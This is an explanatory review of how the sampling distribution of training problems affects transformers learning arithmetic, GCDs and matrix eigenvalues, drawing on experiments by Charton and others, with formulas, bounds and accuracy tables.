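# How the choice of training distribution affects neural networks on arithmetic tasks

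## How arithmetic problems are sampled for training and testing

A neural network can learn arithmetic from examples. A program supplies problems such as 12 + 39 along with the correct answers, and training adjusts the network until its own answers match them. The program's rule for drawing problems sets the training distribution, which is how often each kind of problem appears. Two networks of identical design, trained for equally long on differently drawn numbers, can differ greatly in which problems they solve. Researchers mostly study this on integers, with tasks like addition, multiplication, sums modulo a number and greatest common divisors, because problems are easy to generate and a computer can check every answer. Below, an operand is a number that the network receives as input, and the outcome is the correct answer, so 12 + 39 has the operands 12 and 39 and the outcome 51.

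### From a pair of integers to a training example

*Int2Int* (Charton, 2025), the manual for an open-source program of the same name, describes the usual procedure. A generator draws the operands and computes the outcome. A second component rewrites both as sequences of tokens, the symbols in the network's fixed vocabulary. The network is usually a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and here it translates the problem's sequence into the answer's. For each place in the answer, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program then calculates the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token), averages it over a batch of problems, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the average. Then it draws a new batch.

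The sampling rule does its work through that average. If $p(a,b)$ is the probability of drawing the pair $(a,b)$ and $\ell(a,b)$ is the network's loss on it, training pushes down

$$\sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\ell(a,b),$$

so a problem that is twice as common counts twice as much. A network that gave every correct answer with certainty would minimise this sum whatever the probabilities were. Real training stops well short of that, and until then the probabilities decide which errors weigh most. Rare problems can more or less vanish: Charton notes that averaging over a large batch dilutes the edge cases.

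Numbers are encoded as sequences of digit tokens in a chosen base, which is the number of different digits available. For example, 160 is written as 1, 6, 0 in base 10, but as the two tokens 5 and 10 in base 30, because 160 = 5 × 30 + 10. A larger base makes sequences shorter and the vocabulary bigger. It also changes which divisibility checks need only the last token, as Charton (2023) points out in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*. In base 10, the last digit is enough to tell whether a number is divisible by 2, 5 or 10, and in base 30 it is also enough for 3.

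A transformer also needs information about the order of its tokens. Absolute position encoding attaches a separate vector to each place in the sequence, while relative position encoding supplies the distance between two tokens. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) used both, and padded short numbers with a blank symbol so that every input had the same length.

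### Uniform and log-uniform operands

The simplest rule gives every integer in the range the same chance. For operands between 1 and $M$,

$$P(n) = \frac{1}{M}.$$

Sampling numbers digit by digit is practically the same as sampling them uniformly. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) draws each digit independently from 0 to 9, which makes every number of the chosen length equally likely if leading zeros count. Uniform sampling produces mostly long numbers because there are more of them than short ones; nine in ten integers below a million have six digits.

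Log-uniform sampling spreads the operands evenly over magnitudes instead. Charton draws a real number $x$ uniformly between 0 and $\ln M$, computes $e^x$ and rounds to the nearest integer. The integer $n$ comes up whenever $e^x$ lands between $n - \tfrac12$ and $n + \tfrac12$, so

$$P(n) = \frac{\ln(n+\tfrac12) - \ln(n-\tfrac12)}{\ln M} \approx \frac{1}{n \ln M}$$

for every $n$ except the two ends of the range, which get only half an interval. The number 10 is about ten times as common as the number 100. With $M = 10^6$, each digit length from one to six receives roughly a sixth of the operands.

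Problems have two operands, and the program draws them independently, so the probabilities multiply. The contrast then becomes extreme:

| Numbers up to one million | Uniform | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| An operand exceeds 100,000 | 90% | 17% |
| Both operands exceed 100,000 | 81% | just under 3% |
| Both operands are below 100 | about 1 in 10^8 | 11% |
| Both operands are below 10 | about 1 in 12 billion | about 3% |

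Charton trained networks on log-uniform operands for 1,000 rounds of 300,000 examples, or 300 million problems in total. In a run of that length, uniform sampling would produce about three problems with both operands below 100, while log-uniform sampling produces about 33 million. Only 9,801 such pairs exist, so each appears about 3,400 times on average, and even the rarest, 99 with 99, appears about 160 times. A network could memorize these problems. Pairs of six-digit numbers, which make up most of any uniformly drawn test set, are only about 2.8% of the training problems, but that is still about 8.3 million examples.

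Other authors use variants, and the details are not always innocent. Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, wanted zero to be a possible operand, which a logarithm does not allow. They shifted the scale by one:

$$P(n) = \frac{\ln(n+2) - \ln(n+1)}{\ln(M+2)}, \qquad 0 \le n \le M.$$

With $M = 10^6$, this makes zero the most common operand, at 5% of draws. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) draws 95% of operands as 10 raised to a uniform random power between 0 and 8, and the other 5% uniformly so that very large values still appear.

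Another family of rules picks the number of digits first. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) drew a length between 2 and some maximum, then drew two operands of exactly that length, which they called balanced sampling. Like log-uniform sampling, this gives each length an equal share of the operands, but it draws uniformly within a length, so a ninth of the operands begin with the digit 1, compared with about 30% under log-uniform sampling. Using the same length for both operands also makes problems with two long operands more common. With lengths from one to six, two six-digit operands appear in one problem out of 36 if the lengths are drawn independently and in one out of six if the length is shared. The training sets in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) are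 half problems with independently drawn lengths and half problems with a shared length.

### What a rule for operands also decides

The distribution of the operands determines the distribution of the outcomes. When two operands are drawn uniformly from 0 to 999, a thousand ordered pairs sum to 999, but only one sums to 0. Greatest common divisors are even more unevenly distributed, since about 61% of uniform pairs have a greatest common divisor of 1.

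Africa and colleagues trained networks on modular exponentiation, which means finding the remainder when $a^b$ is divided by $c$. They drew $c$ uniformly from 1 to 100. A remainder is always smaller than the divisor, so a remainder of 3 can occur with any $c$ above 3, while 99 can occur only when $c$ is 100. Most outcomes therefore fall below 40. They also tried drawing the outcome first, then redrawing $a$, $b$ and $c$ until they produced that outcome. This evens out the outcomes but changes the distribution of the operands, because a large remainder requires a large $c$.

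The distribution of operands also determines how often carries occur. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studies sums of numbers with up to three digits. Under uniform sampling, the units column produces a carry for 45 of the 100 possible digit pairs, and a later column does so for 55 of 100 when it receives a carry from the right. As a result, about 17% of sums have no carry, 36% have one, 34% have two and 14% have three. Unbroken chains of carries become rarer as they get longer. This imbalance is mild compared with the one in operand length, since both operands have a single digit in only 0.01% of problems.

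Lee and colleagues corrected the imbalances in length and carries separately before combining the two corrections. To balance length, they used a training set of 10,000 sums with all 100 one-digit additions, 900 two-digit ones and 9,000 three-digit ones. To balance carries, they included about 2,500 examples of each carry count from zero to three. Balancing carries does not necessarily balance length, because a set with perfectly even carry counts can still consist almost entirely of three-digit numbers.

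Difficulty is harder to define, but some tasks have a reasonable proxy for it. In comparing two four-digit numbers to find the larger, the hard cases are those where the leading digits agree. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, observed that uniform sampling undersamples these cases. Two uniform four-digit numbers share their first digit one time in nine, their first three digits one time in 900, and are identical one time in 9,000. Their balanced alternative forces the first zero, one, two, three or four digits to agree, each in a fifth of the examples, which raises the share of identical pairs from almost none to at least 20%. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) oversamples operands of similar size for much the same reason. Departing from uniform sampling can therefore make a training set harder as well as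 easier.

Researchers can also change the distribution of operands without changing the distribution of outcomes. This holds exactly for sums modulo 100 in the set-up of Jelassi and colleagues, where the first operand comes from a fixed list of 5,000 values and the second is uniform up to 100,000. The second operand is equally likely to end in any two digits, and adding the first only permutes those endings, so every remainder from 0 to 99 is equally common whatever values are on the list. For greatest common divisors, the separation is only approximate. Log-uniform operands raise the share of pairs with greatest common divisor 1 only from about 61% to about 62%, but they make a greatest common divisor of 100 roughly half as frequent. Charton's statement that they have no impact on the distribution of outcomes is therefore nearly right for common outcomes but not for rare ones. If anything,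 the change makes large divisors harder to learn, so a gain on them could not come from seeing more of them.

### Three ways for a test to differ from training

Papers on this subject often use "out-of-distribution" to mean different things. Most commonly, it means that the test numbers fall outside the range of the training numbers. Jelassi and colleagues trained on numbers of up to five digits and tested additions of numbers with up to 20. They count a test as in-distribution when its numbers have as many digits as the training numbers and as out-of-distribution when they have more. Answering correctly on such longer numbers is called length generalisation. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) separates upward generalisation, to larger numbers, from downward generalisation, to smaller ones, and argues that downward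 generalisation is not automatic either. Its counterexample is a network that fails on shorter numbers after training only on pairs of full-length numbers whose leading digits are both above 5, which means every sum in the training set begins with a 1.

A test can instead cover the same range with different frequencies. Charton, Hayat and Lample drew this distinction for more advanced mathematics in *Learning advanced mathematical computations from examples* (2020), where some test problems are drawn from other distributions over the same space and others fall outside that space. Training on log-uniform operands and testing on uniform ones changes the frequencies, but every test problem could have appeared in training, though perhaps very rarely. Nogueira and colleagues also changed the frequencies in their main design. They trained on numbers with balanced lengths and tested on uniformly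 sampled numbers, about 90% of which had the maximum number of digits. Both tests would count as in-distribution under the definition based on length.

The remaining possibility is that training leaves out some numbers within its range. Lee and colleagues removed 500 randomly chosen numbers, half of those possible, from the operands of three-digit addition. Networks that wrote their answers last digit first still added the missing numbers without error. But when training included no 5 in the units place, accuracy on sums with a 5 there fell from 99.9% to 66%. Which numbers are missing seems to matter more than how many. The random removal still left plenty of examples of each digit in each place, while the other left no examples of a 5 in the units place. Nearly all training sets have small random gaps. The fixed list of 5,000 first operands used by Jelassi and colleagues leaves out some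 95% of the possible values, and all their addition networks still scored 100% on five-digit tests.

### Natural and stratified test sets

Test problems need their own sampling rule, and Charton used two. A natural test set has uniformly drawn operands, with no control over how often each outcome occurs. A stratified test set has about the same number of problems in each class, here each greatest common divisor from 1 to 100. To build it, his program draws a divisor $k$ uniformly from 1 to 100, draws two numbers up to $M/k$ with no common divisor greater than 1, and multiplies both by $k$. A set of 100,000 problems then has about 1,000 for each divisor.

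Accuracy on the natural set estimates how likely the network is to get a random pair right, while the stratified set is used to count how many of the 100 divisors it has learned. In a sample log in Charton's manual, 5,949 of the 10,000 natural test pairs have greatest common divisor 1 and three have greatest common divisor 40. A network that got all three wrong would lose only 0.03 percentage points of accuracy.

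Africa and colleagues made a similar split, using one evaluation set with uniformly sampled operands and another with uniformly distributed outcomes. Researchers can also stratify test sets by properties other than the outcome. Zhao and colleagues tested number comparison on pairs that differ in a single digit, grouped by the position of that digit. Experimenters have to know which classes matter before they build such a set, and the outcome alone does not identify classes based on carries or leading digits.

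### The main views

One view is that training problems should follow the same distribution as the test, so that the training loss weights each problem as the final score does. Another is that training should include more easy examples than the test, since Charton got his best results on uniformly drawn tests from networks trained on log-uniform numbers. A third is that the sampling rule is secondary and researchers should focus on how numbers are written, as Nogueira and colleagues argue, or on the network itself, as *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) does with digit-specific position encodings.

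## The case for training on the test distribution

The usual advice in machine learning is to draw training examples from the same distribution as the test. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that most theory in the field assumes this match. The advice is unusually easy to follow in arithmetic, since a program generates the problems.

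### The argument from average loss

Training lowers the average loss under the training distribution $p$, while the test score is an average under some other distribution $q$. Suppose operands run up to a million and are drawn log-uniformly for training but uniformly for the test. Pairs in which both operands exceed 100,000 make up just under 3% of the training problems and 81% of the test problems. If the network's error rate on those pairs falls by ten percentage points, its average error falls by about 0.3 points on the training problems and 8.1 points on the test. A network with limited size and training time will therefore improve mostly on problems that contribute little to the test score.

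There is a standard correction, called importance weighting, which multiplies each training loss by the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\sum_{a,b} q(a,b)\,\ell(a,b) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,w(a,b)\,\ell(a,b), \qquad w(a,b) = \frac{q(a,b)}{p(a,b)}.$$

This requires that every test problem has some chance of appearing in training, and that its correct answer is the same in both. In the lecture slides *Advanced Machine Learning*, Mohri treats the second condition as a special case of the general problem. Arithmetic always meets that condition, because 12 + 39 is 51 however often it comes up.

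The weights can be extreme. In the example above, a pair of operands near 500,000 gets a weight of about 48, and a pair near 50 gets about one two-millionth. A small share of the problems dominates each batch, which makes the average noisy. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 300 million weighted log-uniform problems estimate the uniform test loss about as precisely as 6 million uniform ones. Weighting works even worse in the other direction. With uniform training and a log-uniform test, the pair 50 and 50 gets a weight of about two million but turns up once in a trillion draws. Drawing the problems directly from $q$ avoids the need for weights, so for arithmetic the argument supports matched sampling.

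### A bound on the error

Ben-David and colleagues asked how badly a classifier can do when the two distributions differ. They call the training distribution the source, $S$, and the test distribution the target, $T$. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, their main bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

Here $h$ is the trained network, $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is its error rate on the source, $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is its error rate on the target, and $\mathcal H$ is the set of functions that the network design can represent. The middle term is the largest difference, over all pairs of functions in $\mathcal H$, between how often the two functions disagree on source problems and how often they disagree on target problems. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any function in $\mathcal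 H$ achieves. If $\lambda$ is large, no function in $\mathcal H$ does well on both distributions, so training on the source cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the target.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the function that achieves $\lambda$. On target problems, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ higher on target problems than on source problems. On source problems, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. The theorem covers yes/no classification, but the same steps work for any answer that is either right or wrong, including a whole number. The omitted sampling term accounts for estimating the divergence from finite samples, which is unnecessary when the sampling rules are known exactly.

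For arithmetic, $\lambda$ is zero if the network design can represent the operation over the whole range, so only the middle term can raise the bound above the error on the training distribution. Suppose the design can also represent two functions that always disagree when both operands exceed 100,000 and agree everywhere else. Going from log-uniform to uniform operands then gives a middle term of at least 0.81 − 0.03 = 0.78. Even for a network with no errors on log-uniform problems, the bound could guarantee no more than 22% accuracy on uniform ones. An earlier version of the bound in the same paper uses a stricter divergence, taken over every possible subset of problems. That divergence is at least 1.56 here, and since an error rate cannot exceed 1, this version gives no guarantee.

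The paper also studies training on a mixture, with weight $\alpha$ on the target error and $1-\alpha$ on the source error. The mixed error differs from the target error by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H} + \lambda)$. Mixing can help when labelled target examples are scarce, as when a new email user has marked only a few messages as spam. For arithmetic, a program can generate plenty of labelled target examples, so the bound gives no reason to train on anything except the target.

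### Evidence that a mismatch hurts

Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) ran a widely cited early test in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*. They generated two million training questions for each of many types of school mathematics, written as text, and trained several networks on all of them. The interpolation tests covered the same question types, which were varied enough that at most 2% of the test questions could have appeared in training. The extrapolation tests used larger numbers, more terms or more steps than the training questions. The transformer averaged 76% on interpolation and 50% on extrapolation. A simple LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, averaged 57% and 41%.

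Comparing those averages doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the shift, because only some question types have an extrapolation version, so the individual results are more informative. The networks did well at adding and subtracting larger numbers than any in training, but failed completely at adding more numbers than they had seen in one sum. They also failed on some unusual sums within the training range. Training included sums of up to ten random integers, yet both the LSTM and the transformer gave 6 for a sum of seven ones, and wrong answers for longer sums of ones. Random sampling almost never produces seven equal operands. Saxton and colleagues had no good explanation, but guessed that the networks rely on differences between the numbers to keep track of partial sums.

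Even the interpolation test did not match training exactly. The generator has a setting that controls how many different questions it can produce, often by limiting how large the numbers can be. Training typically used values of this setting drawn uniformly from 3 to 10, while the test always used 8, so many training questions came from smaller ranges than the test questions did.

The range of answers in the training data matters as well as the range of operands. *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension* (2022) trained networks to add pairs of numbers between 500 and 1,500, whose sums run from 1,000 to 3,000. It reports that the transformer handled some operands outside the training range, but only where the sum stayed between 1,000 and 3,000. The suggested reason, which also supports matching the training distribution to the test distribution, is that producing an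 answer outside that interval never lowered the training loss.

Nobody chooses the distribution of operands for language models, which learn from large collections of text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each integer occurs in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public text collection, and tested models trained on it. The largest was GPT-J-6B, with six billion parameters. Each prompt gave a few solved examples, followed by a problem with a first operand below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. With 2 to 16 solved examples, GPT-J-6B got 36% to 43% of multiplication problems right overall, but its accuracy was 71 to 78 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of first operands than on the least frequent tenth. For addition, it got about 90% right, and the difference was 15 to 17 points. Even the rarer operands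 occurred in the text on the order of millions of times.

Razeghi and colleagues rightly make no causal claim, because frequent numbers also tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87 however often each appears in the training data. Size is a weaker explanation for the gap of more than 20 points in multiplication accuracy between 24 and 23, though 24 has more small factors. One task, converting decades to years, showed no gap between frequent and rare numbers. It only requires adding a zero, and the model got nearly every answer right once the prompt contained eight examples.

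### Where more recent language models stand

Work from 2025 and 2026 differs from earlier results on addition and partly agrees with them on multiplication. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* reports that 2025 language models were nearly perfect at comparing and sorting numbers and excellent at addition. Without long written-out reasoning, every model was still very poor at multiplication and division, scoring no higher than 60% on a measure based on relative error. Models that wrote out their reasoning did better, but they used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

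Poor knowledge of individual numbers no longer looks like the main obstacle. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) recovered a number's value almost perfectly from the vector an open model uses to represent it. The small remaining imprecision accounts for a large part of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic, and correcting the vectors reduced those errors. Rarer numbers may get less precise vectors, which would be one way for frequency in text to affect calculation, but this is a conjecture.

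Recent papers still treat frequency in the training data as important. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) cites work from 2024 in which performance on various tasks, including numerical ones, depends on how probable the input, the task and the output are. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists the shortage of long numbers in training text as one structural cause of errors, though its evidence for a link with operand frequency dates from 2023. Rarity is still hard to separate from difficulty. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) measures the load of a word problem by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, because larger numbers have more digits and are probably also rarer in training data. If accuracy falls as this load rises, the cause could be either rarity or difficulty.

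### What exact answers change

In many applications, the best function for one distribution differs from the best function for another because the labels are noisy or the model is too simple to fit everything. Matching the training distribution to the test distribution then helps no matter how long the model trains. Arithmetic has exact answers, so a fully correct network scores perfectly on any test distribution. Matching therefore matters only insofar as it affects which solution training finds, how quickly it finds it, and how that solution performs on problems that were rare or absent in training.

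The argument for training on the test distribution $q$ therefore depends on the empirical claim that a network trained on $q$ reaches a lower loss on $q$ than networks trained for equally long on any other distribution. The formula for average loss doesn't guarantee this, because it defines the quantity to minimize but not how hard it is to minimize.

### Charton's eigenvalue experiments

Some of the clearest evidence against matching the training distribution to the test distribution comes from numerical linear algebra. A symmetric 5 × 5 matrix has five eigenvalues, which are the factors by which it stretches space along certain perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors. In *Linear algebra with transformers*, Charton (2021) trained transformers to compute the eigenvalues of such matrices from their entries. An answer counted as correct if its total error was within 2%.

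The default way to generate a random symmetric matrix is to draw its entries independently, here uniformly between −10 and 10. The result is called a Wigner matrix. As the matrix grows, the distribution of its eigenvalues approaches a semicircle centred on zero:

$$p(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{4\sigma^2-\lambda^2}}{2\pi\sigma^2}, \qquad |\lambda| \le 2\sigma,$$

where $\lambda$ now stands for an eigenvalue and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the eigenvalues. To produce other distributions, Charton drew a symmetric matrix with Gaussian entries and split it into eigenvectors $P$ and eigenvalues $D$, so that $M = PDP^T$. He then replaced $D$ with new eigenvalues $D'$ from the distribution he wanted and multiplied the parts back together as $PD'P^T$. The eigenvectors still point in all directions equally often, so only the eigenvalues change. The Laplace distribution, one of his choices, has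 a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so it yields many small eigenvalues and a few very large ones.

These are the accuracies, in percent, on test matrices whose eigenvalues have the same standard deviation as those of the basic Wigner training set:

| Training matrices | Wigner | Positive | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wigner, one scale | 100 | 0 | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| Wigner, many scales | 98 | 0 | 60 | 59 | 53 |
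| Wigner and positive | 99 | 99 | 23 | 23 | 20 |
| Wigner and Gaussian | 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 90 |
| Wigner and Laplace | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Laplace only | 99 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Gaussian, uniform and Laplace | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

The network trained on Wigner matrices had perfect accuracy on its own distribution but did poorly on all others. Scaling up the entries of the test matrices by 10% cut its accuracy to 26%. The network trained only on matrices with Laplace-distributed eigenvalues scored 99% on Wigner matrices. Variety in the training data was not enough on its own to produce this generalization. A network trained on Wigner matrices at many scales still scored 0% on matrices with positive eigenvalues, and adding positive matrices to the training set improved accuracy on those matrices and almost nothing else.

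The bound from Ben-David and colleagues cannot explain this asymmetry, because its divergence term and its $\lambda$ stay the same when source and target are swapped. The Wigner network has almost no error on Wigner matrices and 74% error on Laplace matrices, so the two terms must sum to at least 0.74 (ignoring the 2% tolerance, which the theorem does not cover). For a network trained on Laplace matrices and tested on Wigner matrices, the bound therefore allows an error of at least 74%, but the actual error was 1%. The bound covers the worst function that the architecture can represent, whereas training produces one function, which depends on the data.

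A year later, Charton (2022), in *What is my math transformer doing?*, compared seven training distributions with seven test distributions. The additions were the absolute values of semicircle and Laplace eigenvalues, and the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which comes from multiplying a random matrix by its own transpose. All three give no negative eigenvalues. The accuracies for 5 × 5 matrices, again in percent, were:

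| Training | Semicircle | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace | Marchenko–Pastur | Absolute semicircle | Absolute Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semicircle | 100 | 34 | 36 | 39 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Uniform | 93 | 100 | 76 | 70 | 2 | 92 | 70 |
| Gaussian | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Laplace | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Marchenko–Pastur | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 76 |
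| Absolute semicircle | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 100 | 78 |
| Absolute Laplace | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Networks trained only on matrices without negative eigenvalues failed on every test matrix that had any. They scored 4% to 5% on the uniform, Gaussian and Laplace tests, which is roughly the share of those matrices with no negative eigenvalues.

In a direct test of the matching argument, the mismatched networks also learned faster. The network trained on semicircle matrices needed 3.6 million examples to reach 99% accuracy on them, while the Laplace network needed 2.7 million and the Gaussian network 2.4 million. On absolute semicircle matrices, the matched network needed 4.5 million and the Gaussian network 2.1 million.

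With 8 × 8 matrices the difference was larger. The Gaussian and Laplace networks reached 99% on semicircle matrices after 11.4 and 13.2 million examples, while the best matched network was still at 0.5% after 36 million. It probably needed more examples, since Charton's earlier Wigner networks had reached 99% on 8 × 8 matrices with about 60 million. For 10 × 10 matrices, he compares his Laplace and Gaussian networks, which reached full accuracy after 12.9 and 23.1 million examples, with a Wigner network that reached only 25% after 360 million. That comparison overstates the advantage of the new distributions, because the new networks were also deeper. The advantage is much smaller against the Wigner networks in the 2021 paper with 8 and 12 layers in the part that generates the answer, which reached 99% on 10 × 10 matrices after 85 and 37 million examples.

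Charton concludes that his networks do more than interpolate between memorised examples, because a matrix drawn from the Gaussian or Laplace distribution has all positive eigenvalues only 0.4% of the time at size 8 × 8 and 0.1% at 10 × 10. But 0.4% of 36 million training matrices is still about 144,000. Gaussian and Laplace sampling plausibly produce the kinds of matrices found in the other distributions, though some only rarely. Wigner matrices cover this range less well, because their eigenvalues tend to be spaced apart, so they are all positive or nearly equal much less often than independently drawn eigenvalues.

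He tested a related explanation, that long-tailed distributions help because they supply more edge cases. For matrix inversion, the edge cases are matrices whose largest eigenvalue is many times their smallest in absolute value. Uniform eigenvalues produce the fewest of these, yet the network trained on uniform eigenvalues generalised as well as the Gaussian and Laplace networks, so he dropped the explanation.

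The same inversion experiment provides the best evidence in either paper for training on the test distribution. When tested on semicircle matrices, the network trained on them scored 81%, compared with 67% for uniform training, 65% for Laplace and 62% for Gaussian. However, it also generalized the least to other distributions, scoring 18% to 26% on the uniform, Gaussian and Laplace tests.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to whole numbers. Eigenvalues vary smoothly with the entries of a matrix, and an answer only has to be within 2%, whereas changing an operand by 1 can turn a greatest common divisor of 100 into 1. Integer tasks also provide counterexamples to training on the test distribution. Log-uniform operands raise scores on uniformly drawn greatest common divisors, and matched sampling fails on long modular sums.

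### Learning functions that training left out

Importance weighting breaks down completely when the test contains problems that training never produces. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, studied such a case with functions of the form

$$z = ax + by \bmod 29.$$

There are 29² = 841 functions, one for each pair $(a,b)$. The network does not receive $a$ and $b$, so it has to work out the rule from up to 32 solved examples of one function, each consisting of $x$, $y$ and $z$. He et al. trained the network on some of the functions and tested it on the rest.

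The number of functions in training mattered most. Six-layer networks began to solve functions they had never seen once training included about 256 functions, or 30% of the total, and a larger modulus required more. Networks trained on fewer functions in effect matched the examples against a memorised list, while those trained on more combined the examples. If $(2,3)$ gives 5, for example, then $(4,6)$ must give 10, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. A four-layer network also learned to add such multiples together, which lets it solve nearly any input once it has about ten examples. The held-out functions lie within the range covered in training, like the randomly removed operands in the addition experiments of Lee and colleagues, so solving them falls short of generalising to larger numbers.

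As accuracy on new functions rose, accuracy on the training functions fell. The matching argument would lead us to expect this drop on a test limited to the training functions. With 256 functions, the six-layer network also became less accurate on new functions as training continued, so He and colleagues had to stop training early to preserve that accuracy.

The way functions were grouped also mattered. He and colleagues included every training function equally often in each batch and gave them all the same sequence of inputs. When they drew batches at random instead, the networks learned none of the functions, even though each function still appears equally often in the long run. They also chose the training functions in sets of four that share values of $a$ and $b$, so that a network could build on a coefficient it had already learned. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty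 for Delayed Generalization* (2026), which uses the same family of functions, keeps the shared inputs and a similar rule for choosing the training functions.

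## The case for more small numbers: greatest common divisors

Charton's work on the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers is the whole-number counterpart to his eigenvalue experiments. With operands up to one million, networks trained on log-uniform pairs did better on his natural test set than networks trained on uniform pairs, even though the test pairs are uniform.

Computing the greatest common divisor (GCD) matters for arithmetic with fractions. In separate experiments, Charton trained transformers on fractions built from integers up to 100,000. The models compared two fractions almost perfectly, but in base 10 they reduced a fraction to lowest terms only 0.14% of the time, and they scored 0% on adding and multiplying fractions. All three failed tasks require a GCD because the answer has to be in lowest terms.

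### What networks learn from uniform operands

Charton's standard network is a transformer with four layers and eight attention heads. It trains on fresh random pairs in epochs of 300,000. In base 10, the best of six networks trained on uniform operands answered 84.7% of the natural test correctly, but got only 13 of the 100 GCDs right on the stratified test. Results in other bases ranged from 61.3% accuracy and one correct GCD in base 997 to 96.8% accuracy and 38 correct GCDs in base 420. Network size made almost no difference. In base 30, a one-layer network with about 300,000 parameters scored 93.3%, and a 24-layer network with about 700 million scored 93.4%.

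Three rules describe nearly all the answers these networks give:

1. All pairs with the same GCD get the same answer.
2. The GCDs that the network gets right are products of primes that divide the base.
3. Every other pair gets the largest of those learned GCDs that divides the true one.

In base 10, the 13 GCDs that the network predicts correctly are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. The numbers 120,030 and 120,045 have a GCD of 15, but the network outputs 5. It outputs 1 for every pair with a GCD of 7, and 4 for every pair with a GCD of 36.

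Charton explains this by noting that some divisors can be checked from a number's last digits. In base 2, the network only has to count the zeros at the end of each operand and take the smaller count. In base 10, a number is divisible by 4 exactly when it ends in one of 25 two-digit combinations (00, 04, 08, up to 96), which a network can learn as a list. No such list exists for 3, because divisibility by 3 depends on every digit. Charton adds that in practice networks learn only the divisors that can be checked from the last two digits. This is true for bases 210 and 420 but not for small bases, since the base 10 network learned 16, which takes four digits to check.

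About 6.8% of uniformly sampled pairs have a GCD of 3, compared with 3.8% for 4 and 2.4% for 5. The base 10 network learns to predict GCDs of 4 and 5 but not 3, so rarity does not explain the failure.

Learning happens in jumps. When a network learns a new prime power, it also learns the products of that power with the GCDs it already predicts correctly. In base 30, the network started with 17 correct GCDs. It learned 25, 50, 75 and 100 together around epoch 50, then 8, 24, 40 and 72 around epoch 220, and finally 27 and 54 around epoch 660.

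In large bases, networks sometimes also learn small primes that do not divide the base, after a long period without progress. One base 1000 network correctly predicted 13 different GCDs after 84 epochs, then did not improve for about 100 more. Its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 then rose from 0.2% to 93% within five epochs, and by epoch 220 it correctly predicted 22 GCDs. Charton calls this grokking, a term for sudden generalisation long after a network has memorised its training set, but he notes that the usual definition does not fit because his networks train on new examples throughout, not on a fixed set they could memorise.

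### Why a few divisors are enough for a high score

The three rules make it possible to calculate the natural test score in advance. Two random integers are both divisible by $k$ with probability $1/k^2$. After dividing both by $k$, they have no common divisor left with probability $6/\pi^2$, or about 61%. The probability that their GCD is exactly $k$ is therefore

$$P(\gcd = k) = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

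Suppose a network gets a GCD right exactly when it is a product of primes dividing the base $B$. Its accuracy is the sum of these probabilities over all such products. Each prime contributes its own geometric series, and the series multiply:

$$A(B) = \frac{6}{\pi^2}\prod_{p \mid B}\left(1 + \frac{1}{p^2} + \frac{1}{p^4} + \cdots\right) = \frac{6}{\pi^2}\prod_{p \mid B}\frac{p^2}{p^2-1}.$$

The measured accuracies are close to this:

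| Base | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Correct GCDs up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.1% | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 84.4% | 84.7% | 13 |
| 15 | 71.2% | 71.7% | 9 |
| 30 | 95.0% | 94.7% | 27 |
| 210 | 97.0% | 95.5% | 32 |

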